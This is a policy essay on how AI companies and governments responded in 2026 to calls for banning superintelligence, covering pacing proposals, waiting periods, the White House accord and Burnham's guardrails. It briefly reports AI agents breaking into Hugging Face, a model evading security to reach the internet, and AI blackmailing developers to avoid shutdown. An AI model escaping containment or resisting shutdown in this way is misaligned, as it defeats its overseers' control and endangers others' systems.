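OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that stopping the development of artificial general intelligence forever was neither possible nor desirable. According to Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*, the company thinks a halt is impossible because the cost of building AI falls every year, more people are building it, and stopping them would take a global surveillance regime that might still fail.

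The need for surveillance is a reasonable objection to a permanent worldwide ban, but a less convincing one to the 2025 statement, which would allow development to resume once its conditions were met. The inspectors OpenAI proposed would also need to monitor computing power and energy use, so the company had already accepted a good deal of surveillance.

### Amodei's turn to pacing

Amodei gradually came to support pacing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he described the dangers of AI at length but said he believed deeply in "our ability to prevail". Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei dismissed people who were more worried than he was and ruled out strong measures on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. By June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that laws requiring companies to publish their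 safety practices were no longer enough. The next month, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed their employees' letter on pacing.

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what misaligned agents could do. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports his estimate that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

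His plan had three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require the US government to waive antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Infobae points out that Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders monitor the company but doesn't slow it down, while the measures that would slow it depended on others.

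The third step did mention a halt. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei therefore listed a pause as a diplomatic possibility, but the only part he offered to carry out alone was much more modest.

### Agreement and dissent

Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei that frontier AI development needed to be paced, and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Three days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

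These replies were brief. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk named no policy. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under that approach, a company could build a superintelligence and not sell it. This would not address the danger that most worries supporters of a ban, which begins when the system exists.

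Zuckerberg disagreed with the call to slow down together. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Anthropic, paraphrases him as telling the companies to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. He had a point about permission, because nothing prevented Anthropic from slowing down by itself. But a company that does so may lose customers to a less careful rival, which is the problem coordination is meant to solve.

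### The waiting period

Amodei was more specific on 30 November, when he said Anthropic will now wait 14 days after finishing any model more capable than all before it before using it to help make its successors more capable. Safety work is exempt. He asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the period. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

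If a developer has to wait before using each new model to help build the next one, it can complete at most one generation per waiting period. That limit would be 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait. Developers are nowhere near 26 a year, because training a frontier model can take three months or more. A 14-day wait would lengthen a three-month cycle by about 15 percent, and a 90-day wait would double it. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

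The wait would matter most if automation shortened the cycle from months to weeks, which is sensible for a rule meant to prevent an intelligence explosion. But the wait limits how often new generations can appear without limiting how many there can be or how much better each one is, so a company could obey the rule and still reach superintelligence.

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in a federal law. Developers would also have to assess risks before training, disclose serious incidents, accept outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The testers could block the release of a dangerous model. This would prohibit particular products, but the developer could fix the model and try again.

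According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. A regulator with the power to stop a release could misuse that power. The objection applies more strongly to a ban, which would give officials power over all work toward superintelligence.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

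Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal later the same day. Altman wrote that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding" might also be beyond human control, and that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable letting AI become. His post appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

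OpenAI's proposal would limit how far development goes, while Amodei's proposals concern speed and safeguards. OpenAI's is stricter in one respect than the 2025 statement, which would allow any superintelligence that scientists considered safe and the public accepted. OpenAI argues that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, so its limit could rule out a system that had passed every safety test. The limit would rise, though, as safety measures improved and human capabilities grew.

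OpenAI would rely partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a language model predicts text, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Calculating it takes little compute, and OpenAI has decided to publish how its figures change despite their commercial value.

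Perplexity is an odd basis for a limit defined relative to people. Lower perplexity shows that a model has improved, but not whether it can outwit a government or break into a computer. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text and calculate perplexity the same way. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem by proposing to combine perplexity with other evaluations. Its criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have become more capable.

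OpenAI also wrote that it would prefer never to build superintelligence if doing so meant giving up human control of the future. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

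A law enforcing this principle would be close to a conditional prohibition, because a developer who couldn't make the case would have to stop. Altman did not explicitly ask for such a law, and without one OpenAI would judge its own case. The proposal also omits the statement's second condition, proof of public support.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would decide | Could a company still build superintelligence? |
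|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate of progress | Companies, with government support | Yes |
| Anthropic's own rule | Use of its new models in capability research for 14 days | Anthropic | Yes |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same use for 60 to 90 days, and the release of models that fail tests | Government agencies or licensed testers | Yes, if it met the requirements |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | How far AI surpasses people, and progress without safeguards | Developers, through shared standards | Yes, up to a movable limit |
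| Zuckerberg | Whatever each company chooses to restrict | Each company | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Not until both conditions were met |

### Why the developers reject a ban

The developers' first reason for opposing a ban is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying such cures would be a serious loss, but pacing would delay them too, and Amodei accepts a delay of a year or two from pacing because he thinks the added safety is worth it. He and the campaigners therefore disagree about how much delay is justified. That depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and on how much of the medical benefit could come from specialised systems that a narrow ban would allow.

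The second reason is competition. Amodei writes that refusing to build the technology could place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. In the second essay, he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His proposed law would bind only American companies, so repeated waits of 60 to 90 days could use up much of that lead. He replies that the United States can also slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips, and that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If that is right, competition with China is a weaker reason to reject a short pause than he suggests.

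A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models the problem as a race between two players. Each player's best choice depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the other player speeds up to catch up. The newspaper's commentator places Amodei's essay under the second outcome because Amodei assumes that China would not stop.

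In the model, the laggard stops racing when it comes to see losing control as more harmful, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. This implies that the United States should put more effort into sharing evidence of danger with China. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban, and a two-player model leaves out a great deal, so the result is better treated as an argument than as a prediction.

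The commentator also doubts that anyone could verify a limit on the rate of AI self-improvement. Amodei cites the SALT treaties, which capped the number of American and Soviet missiles, but satellites could count those missiles. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. A ban enforced by counting chips might be easier to check than a limit on the rate of self-improvement.

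The last reason is confidence that developers can solve the control problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or of how the company would know when to stop if it couldn't. Amodei conceded in September that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. He could reply that pacing is meant to give them time to learn more. That is a good argument for slowing down, but it doesn't show that a year or two will be enough.

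Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. When Amodei rejects a pause, he seems to be thinking of an American halt that China ignores. If he would accept a verified global pause, his dispute with the campaigners is mostly about diplomacy. If not, he wants superintelligence built for its own sake, and no treaty would settle the disagreement.

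### Whether pacing changes the destination

Andrea Miotti and other supporters of a ban complain that pacing leads to the same outcome, only more slowly. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's "race to the top", the strategy of developing AI carefully so that rivals copy its good practices. He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to set an example there, which encourages its rivals to hurry as well.

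Pacing could still change the outcome if people used the time to solve alignment, or if governments saw a warning sign and decided to stop. But if alignment is still unsolved when the time runs out, somebody has to decide to stop when a finished model is most valuable and rivals are closest behind. Under a conditional prohibition, development would remain illegal until the problem was solved. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Anthropic would judge whether it can.

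The companies also disagree about where they are heading. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that some Anthropic employees have come to expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei disputes the reporting and rejects the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Altman wrote earlier in November that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". Signatories of the 2025 statement could have wanted to prevent even a handover that others consider safe.

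### Statements beside conduct

Ten days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. On 9 November, Anthropic released its most powerful models yet and restricted one of them to vetted organisations. Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." That is a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy, but Amodei had named no target speed, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was pacing itself or keeping to its normal schedule.

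Anthropic later made bigger sacrifices. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of capability research, to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But its 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the gap to pressure from investors.

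One critic accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. The company had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its share prospectus in late October, which it said was to guard against theft of the model. It therefore did not invent the delay for Amodei's essay, but the early disclosure doesn't establish whether it was acting out of restraint or was behind schedule. Investors don't seem to have minded, since the shares were up about 10 percent on the day he published the essay.

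OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Unlike Anthropic's delay, the pause followed an incident in which a model got around security measures to reach the internet. Google has changed course the least. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and on 29 November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress. Google broke no promise, because Hassabis had endorsed coordinated pacing and no coordination existed yet. But its conduct suggests that endorsing coordinated pacing does not by itself slow a developer down.

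AI companies have found it difficult to keep their promise of independent evaluation. Amodei had said that Anthropic could not remove findings from evaluators' reports merely because they were unfavourable. When METR published its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The company may have had good reasons to protect trade secrets, but readers can't check. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are doing something useful by letting evaluators in, but are giving them less than the employee-like access they promised.

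### Commercial interest and political money

Anthropic would gain from rules that held its competitors back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with such rules, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

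This suspicion is more persuasive about the agreement among companies than about the proposed law. Competitors that jointly limit their output are a cartel in the ordinary sense, even if their motive is safety, which is why Amodei needs an antitrust waiver. Courts and voters can challenge public rules with outside testing more easily than a private agreement.

The companies and their leaders have also put money into American elections. In August 2025, Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Brockman gave as an individual, but 15 months later he put his name to OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence. Meta set up its own fund to support candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20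 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign in early 2026 cost $8 million.

There was no vote on superintelligence for this money to influence. Leading the Future's first prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law requiring large developers to publish and follow safety plans. Backers who will pay to defeat a rule that mild would presumably fight a ban much harder.

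The dispute in Washington has been mainly about preemption, a federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules. Amodei opposes broad preemption and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also argues that complying with it should not protect a company from negligence lawsuits. Neither position would obviously benefit Anthropic, since they would expose it to more rules and more claims for damages.

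## How governments responded

No national government appears to have endorsed a ban on superintelligence, whether conditional or permanent. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) noted in October that no country had a law specifically about superintelligence. Some officials have rejected a ban or the international control it would need, some have offered a weaker measure, and others have said nothing about it. The UK changed its response, rejecting Alex Sobel's bill in September and proposing something milder in November.

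| Government or body | Words or action | Date | Response to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects international control of AI | September 2025 and September 2026 | Rejection |
| United States | Signs a voluntary accord with six companies | 29 September 2026 | Weaker measure |
| United Kingdom | Calls Sobel's bill the wrong approach | September 2026 | Rejection |
| United Kingdom | Proposes a G20 agreement on four guardrails | 30 November 2026 | Weaker measure |
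| Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Ask for testing, common standards and perhaps a new institution | 21 September 2026 | Weaker measure |
| UN Secretary-General | Asks for "responsible pacing" | 22 September 2026 | Weaker measure |
| UN human rights chief | Asks for binding rules and independent oversight | September 2026 | Weaker measure |
| France | President Emmanuel Macron asks for stronger controls | September 2026 | Weaker measure |
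| China | Asks for cooperation and human control of AI | September 2026 | Silence on a ban |
| India and Japan | No known statement on a ban | | Silence |

Silence is the hardest response to interpret, because a government that says nothing may oppose a ban, be waiting to see what the United States does, or never have considered the question.

### The United States

In September 2025, a month before the Statement on Superintelligence, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to impose centralised control of AI. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Donald Trump also rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Three days earlier, he had vowed not to allow the "destruction"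 of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

Trump also rejects measures much milder than a ban. Associated Press (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the only guardrails AI needs are a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

When Trump told the General Assembly that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", he probably meant AI in general. The Los Angeles Times reports that he also told the assembly that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence", and his officials have adopted the term. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although nobody has yet built a superintelligence. His statement is therefore poor evidence that he wants what campaigners would forbid, machines that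 outperform everyone at everything. It is still evidence that he does not support a ban, since he made no exception for such machines.

If the new name catches on, it will also make American opinion harder to measure, because voters who call ChatGPT "super intelligence" may think a question about banning superintelligence is about banning ChatGPT.

Vice President JD Vance has sounded more worried. In mid-September, Miotti, who campaigns for a ban, quoted him as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Miotti gave no date or occasion for the remark, so it is hard to know what Vance was responding to or what he said next. Even at face value, the remark is a request that companies stop voluntarily if they judge that the description fits them, not a promise of legislation.

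The administration responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit.

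The reported terms of the accord do not limit what a company may build. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but one could pass every audit and still complete a superintelligence. The accord is closest to the position of Mark Zuckerberg, who wanted each company to police itself. The government also has few means of checking the companies' work. Its AI centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent.

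### The British government before November

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models before it won the 2024 election, but two years later ministers had not published a bill. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. Stan quotes Sobel as wanting "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

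The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then claimed that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence. He told an audience at Labour's party conference that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Neither reason amounts to a ban. Britain could end a shortage of data centres by building more. Copyright law restricts what a developer may copy, not what the finished system can do. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material that it owns or has licensed. A developer that copies material without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to have committed a crime.

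Breese also describes Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence that the training happened in the UK. A developer that trains its models in the United States could probably avoid a similar claim, and most frontier developers are American.

Narayan's argument is also an odd reason to oppose Sobel's bill. If nobody can build a superintelligence in Britain, a domestic ban would place little burden on British companies. He could more plausibly have objected that such a ban would achieve very little. But that objection would not apply to the bill's other main provision, a duty to seek an international ban, which his answer did not address.

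### What changed Burnham's tone

AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he became prime minister in July, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* On 30 November, referring to recursive self-improvement, he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

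He relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who direct the institute. The four-page letter is dated 29 November, and Burnham's office published it the following day.

The directors wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They also said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

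The institute had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. These figures show rapid progress in one dangerous skill, but they are weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to carry out AI research without people, which also requires other skills.

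The directors' warning about safety techniques closely resembles the argument for a conditional ban. Campaigners would say that developers should stop until somebody has reliable evidence that safety methods will work. But Burnham cited the letter in support of international guardrails, so his speech does not count as an official endorsement of a ban.

A cyberattack in late November, which forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, also influenced Burnham. He told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week, thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

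The authorities had not yet identified the attackers. Criminals or a hostile state can use an obedient AI as a weapon, so the attack is not evidence about losing control of a superintelligence. Much of what Burnham announced for Britain itself concerns this kind of misuse. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists a review of every department's cyber defences, £500 million for testing frontier AI and strengthening defences, and a bill on cyber security. This appears to be the bill to which Sobel had proposed adding a "kill switch". The government's own planned amendment is much milder and would only commit it to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

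### The four guardrails

Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts its summit in November 2027. It would contain four guardrails.

| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | What a ban would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | A rule that nobody may build a system until they can show this |
| Transparency | Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | A power to stop work that the reports show to be dangerous |
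| Independent checks | Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks | A penalty for failing the checks |
| Public benefit | AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors | A list of systems that nobody may build |

None of the compact's four guardrails prohibits developing superintelligence. A company could develop it under the compact if it kept the system under control, reported its risks and let experts inspect its work. Sobel's bill would make this a crime even if all the company's safeguards worked.

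The compact is also only a proposal. Burnham has not announced any penalties or a threshold at which development must stop. He has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, but they can refuse. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that the UK should not need the developers' permission and could make transparency a condition of operating there. That would be stricter than Burnham's request but still not a ban.

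Prime Minister Burnham's main principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. This could lead to a ban if governments required developers to prove that they could control a superintelligence before building it, and Sobel could fairly quote the principle when arguing for his bill. But Burnham has not proposed such a requirement, and a politician can sincerely demand human control without supporting a ban if they expect engineers to achieve that control in time.

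Some of what he announced was not new either. He had already promised at Labour's conference, Breese reports, to use the G20 presidency to develop a "new global code" on AI. The main change in November was his urgency. He told MPs that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and as prime minister he can settle disagreements between departments that a junior minister cannot. The committee is meant to pursue the opportunities of AI as well as manage it safely, so its creation does not show that the government has put safety first.

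The parliamentarians who wrote to Burnham in September asked him for a domestic ban and an international agreement through the G20. He has accepted the G20 as the place to negotiate, but wants a different agreement from the one they proposed.

### National leaders at the United Nations

On 21 September 2026, leaders gathering for the General Assembly issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 signatories included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Anthony Albanese of Australia, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They represent 20 countries, not 22 as Aguirre states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and von der Leyen does not represent a country.

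The leaders want companies to test their models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also suggest that UN members explore creating a new institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

This last suggestion is the closest to a ban, since governments that met at a threshold could forbid the next step, but they could also do nothing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that the statement does not explicitly suggest even slowing down.

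The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, did not sign the statement at its launch. Neither did Britain, France, Japan or India, though countries that had not signed could still join. The statement still has some value because its signatories govern large markets and could refuse to admit untested models, but they could not stop development in California or Beijing.

The European Commission does not appear to have said publicly whether it would accept a ban on superintelligence. The best available evidence of its view is von der Leyen's signature, which shows support for testing, verification and human control. That position fits the EU's approach of regulating large models without forbidding them.

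### What UN officials have asked for

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the leaders' statement and supported exploring a new institution. The next day, he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to the General Assembly. Like Dario Amodei, he asked for control over the speed of development. He does not appear to have taken a position on prohibiting superintelligence.

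Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has been more forceful. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". WAM's *UN calls on countries hosting AI technologies, supply chains to work together* (2026) reports that he demanded "cast iron guarantees" of safety "before it is too late". A law based on his description could apply to systems far less capable than a superintelligence, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

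A week later Türk published an open letter to governments and companies. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). He also argued that no company should be able to decide alone which risks the world must accept (Newsbeast, *Προειδοποίηση για πρωτοφανείς κινδύνους από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για τον άνθρωπο*).

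*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) says that Türk also urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, which wants strict measures. If the account is accurate, Türk has come closer to calling for a conditional prohibition than any other senior international official. He would still be asking for pressure to limit the practice, not a law banning it, and his office can't bind governments.

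On 24 September, the institute itself asked for less than a ban. Aguirre, its chief executive, listed what every country should do, including licensing AI companies, making executives criminally liable for significant harm and halting the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. He did not ask countries to ban superintelligence by name, though he may have seen these measures as a more realistic way to prevent it. But a government that answered him with a licensing plan could reasonably say it was giving campaigners part of what they wanted.

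### China and the dialogue with the United States

China's government does not appear to have accepted or rejected a ban. Xi Jinping has said that AI must remain under human control, and the Global AI Governance Initiative he launched in October 2023 includes the same requirement. Almost every government could agree with this. Even governments that want to build superintelligence could, because they expect to control it.

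Newsbeast, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry responded to Amodei's call for pacing in September by asking for cooperation instead of confrontation. The state newspaper Global Times linked his proposal to his support for stricter American export controls and called it a tactic to preserve the United States' technological lead. Its suspicion was understandable, since Amodei wanted China to agree to slow down and also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips. But he had proposed that American companies slow down too, which he would have had little reason to do if he cared only about the American lead.

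The United States and China have agreed to keep talking. Their economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, before Trump and Xi met later that week. On 25 September, Axios reported, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump often uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name does not show that the two countries are negotiating about machines that surpass people.

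An incident channel could let one government warn the other that AI agents had escaped and were attacking foreign computers. It would not limit what either country builds. But an international ban would require both countries to tell each other about dangerous developments, and the channel would let them practise this without first agreeing on a ban.

### Why public majorities have not moved governments

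Polls have found majority support for a ban in the United States and Britain, yet neither government wants one. This may be partly because many voters prefer guardrails. When the AI Policy Institute asked Americans to choose between guardrails and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, they chose guardrails by about three to one. If the British public feels the same way, Burnham is offering most voters what they prefer. That preference doesn't explain Trump's position, because American voters also overwhelmingly prefer guardrails to no regulation.

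There is fairly good evidence that AI was too low a priority to force governments to act. In January 2025, a year and a half before Burnham took office, YouGov found majority support in Britain for banning smarter-than-human AI, but AI did not become central to his programme as a result. He said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue's salience had grown since July. An attack on a government department and a warning from his own experts seem to have had much more influence than the poll.

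American votes on data centres are consistent with this. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports Sanders's claim in the Senate on 2 December that 46 of 47 communities had voted to limit or pause construction. Landes cites a considerably lower count, but both suggest that opposition to AI can produce binding decisions when people dislike a building near their homes. Superintelligence has no comparable local presence, so a legislator can ignore a majority on that subject if she expects voters to choose her for other reasons.

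Rivalry with China is the best-documented reason for the American position, because officials cite it themselves. The Associated Press describes winning the AI race against China as one of Trump's top economic and security priorities. Global Times interpreted a proposal to slow down as an attempt to keep China behind. The two countries therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI companies.

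Rivalry doesn't explain the smaller countries' positions well. The leaders of Iceland and Moldova signed a call for testing rather than a ban, although neither country is racing China to superintelligence. The leaders may have thought a ban would be pointless without the United States and China, or they may have chosen a text that as many governments as possible could sign.

Almost every official response expresses hope that AI will bring economic benefits. The leaders at the UN wrote that AI could improve lives and strengthen economies, and they did not want stricter oversight to make access to its benefits more unequal between countries. Burnham expects AI to bring better healthcare, good jobs and growth. In an Associated Press interview published by the Los Angeles Times, Sanders said he thought Trump was "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown". Trump's promise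 to protect the industry from "destruction" supports this view.

These hopes explain why officials would oppose a broad pause better than why they would oppose a narrow ban on superintelligence, because a narrow ban would leave present AI in use. Officials rarely make this distinction in public. They may doubt that a law could separate useful AI from superintelligence, and the difficulties with the Sanders–Casar bill give them some reason for that doubt.

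There is no good evidence that governments have refused a ban because they doubt the polls. Trump, Burnham and Narayan do not appear to have disputed the figures when explaining their positions. They could reasonably question some of the figures, because the answers depend so much on the alternatives that pollsters offer. But Burnham's government rejected Sobel's bill as the wrong approach, an objection that does not depend on how many people supported it.
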